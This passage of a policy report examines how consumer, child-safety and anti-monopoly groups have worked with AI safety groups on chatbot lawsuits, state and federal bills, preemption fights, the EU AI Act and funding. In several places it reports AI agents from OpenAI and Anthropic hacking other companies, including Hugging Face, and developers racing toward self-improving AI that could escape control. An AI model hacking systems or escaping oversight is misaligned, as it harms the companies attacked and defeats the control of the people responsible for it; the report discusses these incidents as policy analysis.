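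The report found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff to help it oversee the company. OpenAI had until late October to name a second director who would sit only on the nonprofit's board, and by September it had not. By then, Public Citizen was calling for law enforcement to act, as well as for better governance. It made that call in *Big Tech's Recklessness Warrants Civil and Criminal Investigation*, after OpenAI disclosed six further incidents involving its models.

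### The statement against Anthropic

Some of the same people later turned their criticism to Anthropic. On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses Anthropic of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control, and concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company".

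The signatories disagree about almost everything else related to AI. *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) lists among them AI safety researchers, AI ethicists, supporters of open-source models and accelerationists, who want companies to build AI as fast as possible. Joe Allen of Steve Bannon's *War Room* and Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, also signed.

Careful wording probably made this range of signatories possible. The statement accuses Anthropic of having "lobbied for self-serving regulation", which is close to David Sacks's charge of regulatory capture. But Constantin reports that the Center for AI Safety separately accused Anthropic of lobbying to weaken AI safety bills. An accelerationist and a safety researcher could therefore both agree with the accusation while wanting opposite changes to the law.

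Signers from the accountability side included Tristan Harris, Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, Meetali Jain of Tech Justice Law, and Sarah Gardner, who co-founded the child-safety group Heat Initiative. Oliver Hart and the law professors Lawrence Lessig and Katharina Pistor had also signed the 2025 letter about OpenAI.

The organised anti-monopoly movement was again missing. No signatory named at the launch was listed as belonging to the Open Markets Institute, the American Economic Liberties Project, Public Citizen, the Tech Oversight Project or the AI Now Institute. Some of their staff may have signed later, since there were more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). No signatory named at the launch listed an affiliation with Encode either.

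These groups' absence does not mean that they trust Anthropic. Public Citizen had sued it and four other developers six days earlier. A group that distrusts the whole industry might also see little point in singling out one company, especially alongside founders of its competitors, such as Igor Babuschkin, who signed as a co-founder of xAI and River AI.

Many organisations had endorsed the broader principles of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) in March, including the Center for Humane Technology, the Economic Security Project, the American Federation of Teachers and several AI safety groups. Supporting the November statement meant taking a public position against a particular company, which is a harder test of an alliance.

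The statement also gives anti-monopoly campaigners some reason to trust the Center for AI Safety, since the group publicly attacked Anthropic, the developer that critics most often accuse AI safety groups of protecting. It had no obvious effect on investors. Anthropic raised more than $81 billion the next day, in the largest share offering ever.

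## Do child-safety and consumer campaigns advance rules on catastrophic risk?

Sarah Gardner and Meetali Jain, who both signed the statement against Anthropic, work mainly on more familiar harms. Gardner campaigns for children's safety online, and Jain's organisation sues AI companies on behalf of bereaved families. People worried about catastrophic risk could see such work as a great help or as a distraction.

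On the hopeful view, a bereaved mother can persuade legislators who would never read a paper about loss of control. Child-safety groups also have experienced organisers and lawyers who know how to obtain documents from technology companies. Many of their legal claims would apply to harms of any size. For example, a court ruling that a developer must test a chatbot properly before release would also help people who worry about biological weapons.

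On the sceptical view, legislatures have limited time, and after passing a chatbot law they can tell voters they have dealt with AI. Such a law may limit how long a teenager can talk to a chatbot without restricting the most capable model, which is used inside a company and has no teenage users. AI companies can accept such rules and sometimes support them.

### Lawsuits over users' deaths

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI, a service that lets people talk to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October. One of her claims was strict product liability, under which a plaintiff must show that a product was defective and caused harm, but not that its maker was careless.

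In May 2025 a federal judge, Anne Conway, let the claim go ahead. According to Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), she rejected the argument that software could never be a product. But she treated the app as a product only where Garcia's claims concerned its design, not its ideas or expression. A missing age check is a matter of design, whereas a chatbot's advice is closer to an idea.

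That distinction could matter a lot for catastrophic risk. In 1991 a federal appeals court ruled that the publisher of a mushroom guide was not liable to two readers who ate poisonous mushrooms after relying on it and needed liver transplants. An AI company could cite that ruling in its defense if its model explained how to make a toxin, though the victims could reply that the missing safeguard was a design defect. The defense would be much weaker if an AI agent broke into a hospital's computers, because the agent would have acted, not just provided information.

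Garcia had sued both Character.AI and Google, and they agreed to settle with her and several other families in January 2026, before a jury heard her case. Conway's ruling therefore shows only that a family can bring this kind of claim.

The cases against OpenAI have also left the main question open. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued the company over his suicide. They alleged that ChatGPT had given him information about suicide methods and "pulled Adam deeper into a dark and hopeless place", the Los Angeles Times (2025) reported. Seven more suits followed in November, four of them over suicides. The plaintiffs accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings, according to Fortune (2025).

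California has since brought many of these suits together before one court in San Francisco, as the Tech Justice Law Project's *Case Update* explains. When KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* appeared on 1 December 2026, the families were still waiting to learn whether OpenAI could be held legally responsible.

California courts disagree about whether software such as a social media platform is a product. In a case about social media addiction, a judge decided that platforms were not products, so the product liability claims never reached the jury. The plaintiffs still won by proving negligence, according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*. Negligence may be the more useful claim for AI safety too, because the court must consider what a careful developer would have done.

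### Lawsuits that reach further

Families in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, have brought claims much closer to the misuse cases AI safety groups fear. In seven lawsuits, they accuse OpenAI of negligence over a school shooting on 10 February 2026. They allege that the company had flagged the shooter's account for "gun violence activity and planning" but failed to tell the authorities (Michigan Public, 2026). The harm fell on people other than the user, as it would in an engineered epidemic, where most victims would never have used the model that helped cause it.

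If a court decides that OpenAI had a duty to report the shooter, a developer whose staff notice someone planning to start an epidemic would probably have one too. In a suit over a different shooting, at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. A duty to report might also lead companies to pass on many harmless private conversations to be safe.

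State attorneys general have gone further. On 14 October 2026 eight of them sued OpenAI, mainly alleging that it told parents and other customers its products were safe when they were not. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the complaints also covered rogue agents and cited OpenAI's own admissions about the Hugging Face hack. Iowa added a separate count over how OpenAI tests autonomous agents. The states also cited the company's unkept pledge of computing power for safety research as evidence that it had misrepresented itself.

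Prosecutors who learned their methods in social media cases are now asking courts to examine the testing of unreleased models. Their cases are some of the best evidence for the hopeful view that child-safety and consumer campaigns advance rules on catastrophic risk, though so far they consist of allegations.

The lawsuit that Public Citizen and three other groups filed on 12 November drops the focus on children almost entirely. Gardner's Heat Initiative is also a plaintiff, and one of the lawyers is from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, so the case brings together child-safety, consumer and AI safety campaigners. The groups are suing under California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets private plaintiffs ask a court to stop an unlawful business practice. The practices they call unlawful include recursive self-improvement and developing artificial general intelligence, according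 to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026).

The law lets an organisation sue over a catastrophic risk without waiting for a catastrophe and finding its victims. A private plaintiff must have lost money or property, but the California Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that an organisation can meet this test by diverting staff time to deal with a threat. Swenson reports that the four groups say they have diverted resources in this way.

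The plaintiffs still have to show that building such systems breaks the law. They allege that the companies endanger public health and interfere with people's use of property such as computers. A judge could accept this argument for the hacks that have already happened but not for a system that nobody has built. California courts can also decline cases that would require them to decide complex economic policy, and a request to freeze frontier AI may well be such a case.

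### What Character.AI's bankruptcy shows about liability

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. In court papers, the company put high costs ahead of possible legal liabilities. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports that the company had more than $50 million in debt and blamed high development costs for its failure. The lawsuits probably contributed, but a company with healthier finances might have survived them.

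American bankruptcy law puts most lawsuits against a company on hold and makes the people suing it compete with its other creditors. Character.AI said it would keep operating while it looked for a buyer, according to CBS News. Law360 reports that the company planned to auction its assets, starting from a $20 million bid by Disney. Buyers in bankruptcy sales can usually take over a business without most of the old claims against it. The threat of liability can therefore help bankrupt a company while its product continues under a new owner.

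This would be much worse with a dangerous frontier model. If a careless developer caused a serious cyberattack, lost in court and went bankrupt, its most valuable asset might be the model. A court would normally want the highest price for it, and the winning bidder could have weaker security than the bankrupt developer.

State attorneys general noticed a similar problem with Character.AI's records of user conversations. According to Law360's *AGs Say Character.AI Chats Must Be Protected In Ch. 11 Sale*, they told the bankruptcy judge that the company should not sell its data until the court had dealt with privacy and the protection of minors. AI safety groups could ask for a comparable rule on model weights that would bar courts from approving a sale until a regulator had checked the buyer's security.

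### What the child-safety bills require

California passed SB 243, its first big law on companion chatbots, in the autumn of 2025. Deaths like Sewell's also led to two federal bills that autumn. Josh Hawley introduced them with two Democrats, the GUARD Act with Richard Blumenthal and the AI LEAD Act with Dick Durbin.

| | SB 243 | GUARD Act | AI LEAD Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main duties | Tell users they are talking to AI; follow a published plan to prevent self-harm content; remind minors to take breaks | Check every chatbot user's age; keep AI companions away from minors | Design AI systems with reasonable care and warn of their dangers |
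| Who can enforce it | Injured people | Federal and state attorneys general | Injured people and attorneys general |
| Would a duty apply to catastrophic risk? | No | Barely | Yes, after harm has happened |

Like SB 53, SB 243 requires companies to publish a safety plan and report on it every year, but the plan and reports cover only suicide and self-harm. An operator could comply even while its model helped an adult plan an epidemic. SB 243 does let people injured by a violation sue for at least $1,000, whereas under SB 53 only the attorney general can punish a frontier developer for breaking its own safety framework.

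The GUARD Act would fine companies up to $100,000 for recklessly offering a chatbot that encourages imminent physical violence. This provision comes closest to addressing catastrophic risk, but a chatbot that only answers a terrorist's technical questions may not count as encouraging violence. Age checks would not help much either, because most people who could start an epidemic are over 18. A developer deciding who may use a model like Claude Mythos 5.2 needs to know who the customers are and what they want it for.

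The AI LEAD Act would apply regardless of the user's age or the kind of AI. It would treat AI systems as products and let people sue a developer over a defective design, which would settle the question that has divided California's courts. A hospital that lost patients because of an AI-enabled cyberattack could sue under it much as a parent could. But if an unreleased model escaped during testing, the developer could argue that it had never supplied a product to anyone.

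California went further for children in September 2026 with SB 1119, named after Adam Raine. It limits how long minors can use chatbots, requires safety plans, and makes operators alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. OpenAI supported the bill, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026). Governor Gavin Newsom signed it the same day as 12 other bills to protect children online.

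The sceptics are therefore mostly right that child-safety laws are narrow, but their claim about political attention is harder to support. In 2025 Newsom signed SB 53 and SB 243 within about two weeks of each other, so California's legislature had time for both subjects. Utah is a better example for the sceptics, because its House Speaker let HB 286 die but promised to move ahead with a narrower bill on companion chatbots.

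### The California ballot proposal

A company can also use a child-safety campaign to get rules it prefers. In October 2025 Newsom vetoed AB 1064, a stricter chatbot bill sponsored by Common Sense Media, which advises parents on media and technology. Its founder, Jim Steyer, responded by proposing to put the rules to California's voters in a ballot measure. OpenAI, whose lobbyists had opposed AB 1064, then proposed a competing measure that largely repeated existing law, according to CalMatters (2026).

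On 9 January 2026, OpenAI and Common Sense Media merged their proposals into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. It would have required companies to work out which users were children and banned advertising targeted at them. It would also have required independent audits, which AI safety groups had failed to keep in SB 53. Steyer called it "the strongest measure of its kind in the United States" in Common Sense Media's announcement. OpenAI pledged $10 million to the campaign, according to Wikipedia's *Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition*.

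Other advocates objected almost at once. Tech Oversight California and the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, which had both sponsored AI bills, wrote to lawmakers that the measure's protections covered only "severe harms" and could leave out emotional distress. LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates* also reports complaints that Common Sense Media had negotiated with OpenAI without the groups it had been working with. Critics also objected that if voters approved the measure, any change would need two-thirds of the legislature, which they considered a poor way to regulate a technology that changes every few months.

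Steyer had a reasonable case for settling. His bill had just failed, OpenAI could afford a long campaign against him, and he said he would use any political tool that got most of what he wanted. But a partner who settles early can leave the others with a weaker law that they cannot easily improve.

OpenAI dropped the plan within five weeks. On 12 February Encode and Fairplay, which campaigns against companies that exploit children online, welcomed the decision in a joint statement. "We cannot have industry writing its own rules when it comes to protecting kids," they said (Fairplay, 2026). They also promised to oppose any bill that copied the measure. In March a wider coalition asked OpenAI to withdraw the measure completely, complaining that it would limit families' ability to sue, according to the privacy group EPIC (2026).

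Later that month Common Sense Media returned to the legislature and backed new proposals from lawmakers including Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who had written AB 1064 and later co-wrote SB 1119. The ballot threat may have helped produce that law by giving OpenAI and the legislature a reason to negotiate.

Encode, an AI safety group, gained nothing on catastrophic risk from this fight, but it showed child-safety groups that it would oppose OpenAI over an issue that mattered more to them. That is better evidence of trust than an endorsement. The main split was among child-safety campaigners, and Encode sided with those who wanted stronger rules.

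### Preemption bargains

A similar split could happen nationally if Congress or the president offered one part of the coalition what it wanted in return for overriding state law. Groups from both movements have opposed overriding state law together, including in one coalition led by Common Sense Media, Encode, Fairplay and the Young People's Alliance. Adam Billen, Encode's vice president of public policy, argued that Big Tech knew it could stall bills in Congress and so wanted to take power from the states, according to Common Sense Media. More than 250 organisations, including unions, artists and parents' groups, also asked Congress not to add a ban on state AI laws to a defence bill, as Demand Progress' *250+ Orgs to Congress* reports.

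President Trump's executive order of December 2025 set up a team in the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and told officials to draft a federal law that would override them. The order offered child-safety groups an exemption in that draft, which was to leave lawful state child-safety laws alone. The exemption applied only to the proposed federal law, so it did not stop the Justice Department from suing over a child-safety law.

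The exemption did not protect SB 53. A group that cared only about children could have accepted the exemption and stopped fighting preemption, leaving Encode to defend the frontier AI law it had sponsored. Public Citizen had no reason to accept because it opposes preemption altogether.

The draft Great American AI Act of June 2026 offered roughly the opposite. It would have given frontier developers federal duties to address catastrophic risk, but barred states from regulating model development for three years. That ban would most obviously apply to laws like SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which govern how developers handle their models. A state limit on how long teenagers may use a chatbot seems more likely to survive, because it regulates a product's use. But if a state required developers to train chatbots not to encourage self-harm, a company might argue that the state was regulating development.

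Whether AI safety groups should accept such an offer depends on the federal duties. If these only required companies to publish a plan, the groups would give up the audits that Encode won in Illinois for something California already has. If the federal government could block a dangerous model, the offer would be much more tempting. Someone who expects dangerous self-improving systems within three years might see little value in keeping the right to pass better state laws in 2029. Consumer groups would lose more, because they rely on states to respond to harms nobody has foreseen.

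Public Citizen and Encode both rejected this kind of trade in September's joint letter to Senate leaders, which asked for federal standards without preemption. They gave up little by doing so, because no strong federal law was on offer in return. They could make the alliance more durable by agreeing now on what they would refuse, such as any federal bill that overrides state law on one partner's issue in exchange for progress on the other's.

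### Which legal tools transfer

The power to demand internal documents in a lawsuit is also very useful for work on catastrophic risk. A family that says OpenAI released GPT-4o too early needs to know how long the company tested it, who objected and what the managers did next. An AI safety researcher would ask the same questions about any frontier model. But settlements can keep the answers secret, so AI safety groups have a reason to support families who want a public trial.

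Laws against deceiving consumers apply to companies' promises about catastrophic risk as much as to their promises about children. But the easiest way for a company to avoid breaking a promise is to promise less, as OpenAI did in its newer safety framework. Deception claims would therefore work better alongside a law that sets minimum commitments.

Liability for damages carries over from child-safety and consumer cases to catastrophic risk only where a company or its insurers could pay for the harm. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes Anthropic's warning to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

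Age checks, time limits, alerts to parents and suicide-prevention plans are worth having for children's sake, but they hardly help with catastrophic risk. An AI safety group that spends a year on them should expect to gain goodwill rather than protection from a dangerous model.

Of these tools, a court order to stop a dangerous practice fits catastrophic risk best, because a judge can issue it before anyone dies. It is also the least certain, since the four nonprofits are asking a court to stop whole lines of research under a law that Californians mostly use against misleading advertisements and unfair charges. Legislators could make such orders easier to get by defining which tests a model must pass and letting a court halt work on any model that fails. Child-safety groups could help pass such a law, but they would have to ask for it specifically, because none of the chatbot bills would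 lead to it on its own.

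## Consumer and accountability groups in the EU AI Act fight

The European Union's AI Act lets a regulator test a company's AI model and take it off the market. Consumer groups, lobbying watchdogs, digital rights campaigners and AI safety groups tried to strengthen the Act, and some later fought to stop governments from weakening it. Its history shows how the Big Tech accountability and AI safety movements behave when politicians are writing rules for the most capable models.

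The main accountability organisations were BEUC, a federation of national consumer groups; Corporate Europe Observatory, which investigates business lobbying in Brussels; and European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights groups. The main AI safety groups were the Future of Life Institute and The Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit.

### How general-purpose models entered the law

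The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act sorted AI by use. It would have banned a few uses, put strict duties on "high-risk" ones such as choosing job applicants, and left most others alone. General-purpose models, also called foundation models, did not fit this scheme because people can use them for almost anything. If a bank had built a loan-scoring tool on a model rented from OpenAI, the bank would have had to show that the tool was safe and fair, even though only OpenAI knew how it had trained the model.

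The Future of Life Institute (2022) proposed amendments to cover such models. That October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the institute and The Future Society joined EDRi and seven other groups in signing Open Future's *Call for better protections of people affected at the source* (2022), a letter to the European Parliament. The signatories wanted developers to manage risks and test their systems before selling them, because customers could not inspect or change the underlying model. They cited extremist content, encouragement of self-harm, anti-Muslim bias and leaks of personal data as examples of harm. So the AI safety groups were already asking for rules on the most capable models, using evidence that rights groups trusted.

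ChatGPT made the subject urgent, and in March 2023 the Parliament's lead negotiators proposed treating systems like it as high-risk. By June the Parliament had settled for requiring foundation model developers to identify and deal with foreseeable risks to health, safety, rights, the environment and democracy, without automatically classing their models as high-risk.

Companies lobbied hard throughout. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) counted 97 meetings on AI that senior Commission officials held with outsiders in 2023. Industry had 84 of them, including ten with Google, and civil society had 12.

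### What each group asked for

| Question | Consumer and accountability groups | AI safety groups |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which models should the law cover? | BEUC: all generative AI, whatever the size of the company | Future of Life Institute: all general-purpose AI, including open-source models. The Future Society: all, but with most duties on about ten developers |
| Who should check them? | BEUC: independent auditors | Future of Life Institute: outside assessors, before release |
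| Should developers monitor their business customers? | Not a main demand | Future of Life Institute: yes |
| What should injured people be able to do? | BEUC: complain to a regulator, get an explanation and sue as a group | Not a main demand |
| Are voluntary codes enough? | Corporate Europe Observatory: no | Future of Life Institute: no |

Access Now's *A civil society statement on fundamental rights* set out EDRi's wider demands, which also covered mass surveillance, policing and migration. The AI safety groups mostly left these issues to others.

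The sharpest disagreement was about size. The Future Society's *Heavy is the Head that Wears the Crown* (2023) proposed three tiers. More than 400 makers of generative AI systems would have the fewest duties, about 14 developers of general-purpose models would have more, and about ten developers of cutting-edge models would have all of them. The group wanted to sort models by training compute, because a developer knows that figure in advance and it roughly predicts what a model can do.

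A month later, BEUC's *EU risks under-regulating generative AI* (2023) objected to a similar plan, warning that only very large companies' systems might be properly regulated. BEUC's *AI Act* (2023), a letter to policymakers, had already pointed out that consumers do not care whether a small or a large company harms them. BEUC is right about companion chatbots that manipulate lonely users, since a small company can easily build one, but The Future Society is right about models that might help start an epidemic. A law can address both by setting solid duties for everyone and adding more for the top tier, so the practical question was how much to require of the lower tiers.

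The Future of Life Institute was closer to BEUC on this. Its *FLI Position Paper* (Brakel and Uuk, 2023) opposed separate classes of general-purpose AI because developers might cut off small European customers to stay in the lighter class. On market power, the paper argued that only a few very rich companies could build these systems, so they could afford outside assessments. It also argued that clear duties on these companies would make it easier for their customers to switch to European suppliers later.

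That was the closest the AI safety side came to the anti-monopoly position. Von Thun, at the Open Markets Institute, complained that the AI Act set guardrails with little regard for the scale and power of the companies behind AI. He warned that such rules could drive out smaller companies unless governments also tackled monopolies, and suggested using another EU law, the Digital Markets Act, to stop dominant companies from discriminating against customers.

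### The dispute of late 2023

By October 2023 the Parliament, the Commission and the national governments were negotiating the final text. Spain, which chaired the governments' side, proposed tiers based partly on computing power. The German start-up Aleph Alpha rejected computing power as a measure in the European AI Forum's *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023), arguing that it shows how large a model is but not how dangerous.

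Under its alternative, developers who published their models and documentation would have had no further duties, while those with closed models would have faced outside testing before release and independent audits afterwards. On audits, the proposal was stricter than the law the EU eventually passed. It would also have suited start-ups with open models. In private, however, Aleph Alpha insisted that the law should regulate only applications, according to lobbying papers described by Corporate Europe Observatory (2024).

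In November France, Germany and Italy circulated an informal paper that took the same position. Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023) reported that they proposed "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct, with no penalties at first. Developers would have published technical sheets on their models, including intended uses and the results of bias studies, according to Agence Europe. The three governments argued that the risks lay in how people applied AI, and TechInformed quotes them as saying the Act should not regulate "the technology as such".

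This argument works fairly well for hiring software, because the same model may be harmless when used for something else, but it works badly for loss of control, because models like those that hacked Hugging Face can do harm before they have any customers.

The Future of Life Institute (2023) compared the paper with the earlier proposals and found that it had the fewest provisions on foundation models. About two weeks before the final talks, the institute and Corporate Europe Observatory both signed Avaaz's *A Call for Strong Protections of Fundamental Rights*, which rejected voluntary codes and asked for compulsory checks on how high-risk AI affects people's rights. Corporate Europe Observatory was willing to campaign beside the institute even though the institute's main message was existential risk. In *Byte by byte*, published the same month, Corporate Europe Observatory had called the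 focus on that risk "useful to Big Tech firms" because it distracted from present harms.

### Mistral, Aleph Alpha and the final text

France and Germany wanted AI companies of their own. Mistral, a Paris start-up founded that spring, had only 22 employees but excellent connections. Its main lobbyist was Cédric O, a former digital minister who had said in 2022 that "we need more regulation" and now warned that the Act would kill European models. Corporate Europe Observatory counted 12 meetings between Aleph Alpha and German ministers and state secretaries between June and November 2023.

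Negotiators reached a deal in December after 36 hours of talks. All developers of general-purpose models have to document them, give information to businesses that build on them, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of free open-source models are exempt from some of these requirements. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce the risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents.

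The law presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53. By the same rule of thumb that puts Switzerland's Apertus at 6 × 10²⁴, a model with 100 billion parameters would reach it after about 17 trillion tokens:

6 × (100 × 10⁹) × (17 × 10¹²) ≈ 10²⁵ operations

A developer can argue that its model is safer than the threshold suggests, and the Commission can add a model below the threshold if its impact is comparable. This partly answers Aleph Alpha's objection.

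The Future Society got its computing threshold, and BEUC got a way for consumers to sue as a group. Neither BEUC nor the Future of Life Institute got compulsory independent checks of models. BEUC's *EU rules on AI lack punch to sufficiently protect consumers* (2023) criticised that omission. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, called the result "perfectly manageable".

In February 2024, before the Parliament's final vote, Microsoft announced a partnership with Mistral and a €15 million investment. Mistral would train and distribute models on Microsoft's servers. People involved in the negotiations had noticed the American companies lobbying less, and the journalist Luca Bertuzzi asked whether the deal was already being prepared at that time. Green members of the Parliament asked the Commission to examine whether Mistral had acted as a front for Microsoft. The Commission said it would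 look at the partnership under competition law. Britain's merger authority soon decided it had no grounds to investigate.

The timing is weak evidence that Microsoft directed Mistral's lobbying. Microsoft's €15 million was a seventh of what Mistral had raised within weeks of its founding, and the start-up had its own reasons to want lighter rules. But the deal seriously weakened the claim that lighter rules would free Europe from American companies. Microsoft earns money when a European challenger that runs on its cloud succeeds. An exemption for European developers would therefore have helped their American suppliers too, which gives both movements a reason to prefer duties based on what a model can do.

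### The Code of Practice

The Act gives little detail on how to assess a systemic risk, so the Commission's new AI Office had independent experts draft a Code of Practice with advice from companies, researchers and campaigners. Signing is voluntary, but following the code is the easiest way for developers to show that they comply with the law.

Campaigners again complained about unequal access. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* quotes a confidential paper in which Meta called one draft "regulatory overreach". The watchdog and its German partner LobbyControl concluded that large technology companies had "structural advantages from early on", according to Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants*. In June 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the EU's Ombudsman about a conflict of interest at the AI Office. BEUC had been advising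 on the code since September 2024, according to its *Feedback to third draft of the AI Act's Code of Practice* (2025), so campaigners had some access, but they had far fewer staff to make use of it.

The third draft, from March 2025, treated the two movements' concerns differently. It required developers to assess loss of control, but moved child sexual abuse images, intimate images made without consent and threats to fundamental rights to an optional list. The drafters argued that these harms come mostly from applications, and that a risk should count as systemic only if it arises from a model's unusual capabilities.

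Rather than accept this, The Future Society and Pour Demain, a think tank that works on advanced AI, joined child-safety and rights groups in signing CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025). The signatories replied that developers shape these risks when they train a model, and that only one of the companies' safety frameworks dealt properly with human rights and child abuse material. This is probably the best European evidence of trust between the movements, because the AI safety groups objected on behalf of their partners even though their own issue was secure.

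The groups had limited success. The final code, published in July 2025, requires signatories to assess four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Companies must consider fundamental rights when they look for further risks, but they have more discretion over the risks they find this way. Mistral signed the code and Meta refused.

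### The campaign for delay

That same month, Mistral joined more than 40 European companies in asking for a two-year pause in the Act's main duties, Euronews (2025) reported. BEUC, EDRi, Corporate Europe Observatory and The Future Society responded in EDRi's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025). They pointed out that companies blamed the delay on missing technical standards, although industry was mainly responsible for the late standards.

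The Commission still proposed a package of changes, the AI Omnibus. In April 2026 EDRi (2026) and other rights groups asked lawmakers to reject all of it, partly because the Commission had not assessed its impact. BEUC sent separate letters about the law's scope. The accountability groups did work together on one issue, saving a public register that includes systems whose makers say they are not high-risk. BEUC, EDRi and Corporate Europe Observatory all signed a letter about it, published by Access Now, and the Parliament and the national governments then backed a weaker version of the register.

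The Parliament adopted the Omnibus in June 2026. Raposo, a critic who thinks the Act regulates too much, called the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) and thought Brussels had mainly gained time. But the Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules that consumer and rights groups cared about most, while the rules on general-purpose models stayed on schedule.

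### What the EU can enforce

This was the position in early December 2026, with the new dates for high-risk systems taken from 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai:

| Rules | Status |
| --- | --- |
| Bans on eight practices, such as social scoring | In effect since February 2025 |
| Ban on AI that makes child abuse images or intimate images without consent | In effect since 2 December 2026 |
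| Duties on general-purpose models | In effect since August 2025, enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk systems sold on their own | From 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems inside regulated products | From 2 August 2028 |

The Commission can now demand documents, test models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A company with $20 billion in turnover could be fined up to $600 million, compared with SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation. But the unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff when these powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

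The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that they covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. The requests therefore served authors as well as people worried about rogue agents. By October the office was also investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their agents had hacked other companies.

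Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute whether the Act reaches that far. One difficulty is that the Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, which could leave out the Hugging Face hack. Microsoft lobbied in 2023 to exempt models "that are not placed on the market", according to *Byte by byte*. If the investigation fails for this reason, a lobbying watchdog and an AI safety group would both have reason to object to the exclusion.

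### Joint letters and separate campaigns

The five organisations often signed letters together, but never all at once:

| Letter | BEUC | Corporate Europe Observatory | EDRi | Future of Life Institute | The Future Society |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Duties on general-purpose AI, October 2022 | | | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Against voluntary codes, late 2023 | | Yes | | Yes | |
| Rights and children in the code, spring 2025 | | | | | Yes |
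| Against delay, July 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | | Yes |
| Against the Omnibus, April 2026 | | | Yes | | |

A missing signature does not prove disagreement, because a group may have written separately or heard of the letter too late. Still, the record suggests separate campaigns that shared particular demands. The groups agreed most easily on what to oppose, such as voluntary codes and delay. BEUC and The Future Society wanted different things from the law's design, and there is little public evidence that they tried to resolve this before the negotiators did. In California, by contrast, the partners wrote a bill together and shared its losses.

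The groups now have a better chance to plan together. Signatories of the July 2025 letter had complained that the Act's Advisory Forum did not yet exist. In November 2026, the forum elected Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe as a co-chair, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. Nicolas Moës, who worked on The Future Society's proposal for tiers, is vice-chair of the scientific panel that advises on the Act. Their organisations signed both 2025 letters. The groups could begin by pressing the AI Office to say whether it will apply the law to models that companies use only internally.

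## Tech-billionaire funding and trust

Much of the funding for anti-monopoly and AI safety groups comes from people who got rich in technology. OpenAI used its subpoenas to find out whether competitors were funding its critics. Anti-monopoly campaigners have a better reason to ask who funds AI safety groups, because they need partners willing to oppose their own donors' companies.

### Who pays for AI safety work

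Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is the largest funder. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that it committed $168 million to AI safety in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track for more than $1 billion in 2026. These totals include technical research, security and building up the field, so they overstate the funding for campaigning. The largest grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new research organisation.

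Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, reported funding about $51 million in grants in 2024. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave the Future of Life Institute about $665 million worth of Shiba Inu coins in 2021. Shiba Inu began as a joke currency, so selling all the coins probably raised less than that.

| Funder | Known sums | Stake in an AI company |
| --- | --- | --- |
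| Coefficient Giving | On track for over $1 billion in 2026 | Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021 |
| Jaan Tallinn | About $51 million in 2024 | Led the same Anthropic funding round; early investor in DeepMind |
| Vitalik Buterin | About $665 million in 2021, on paper | None publicly known |
| Anthropic | $40 million in 2026, to one group | Is one |
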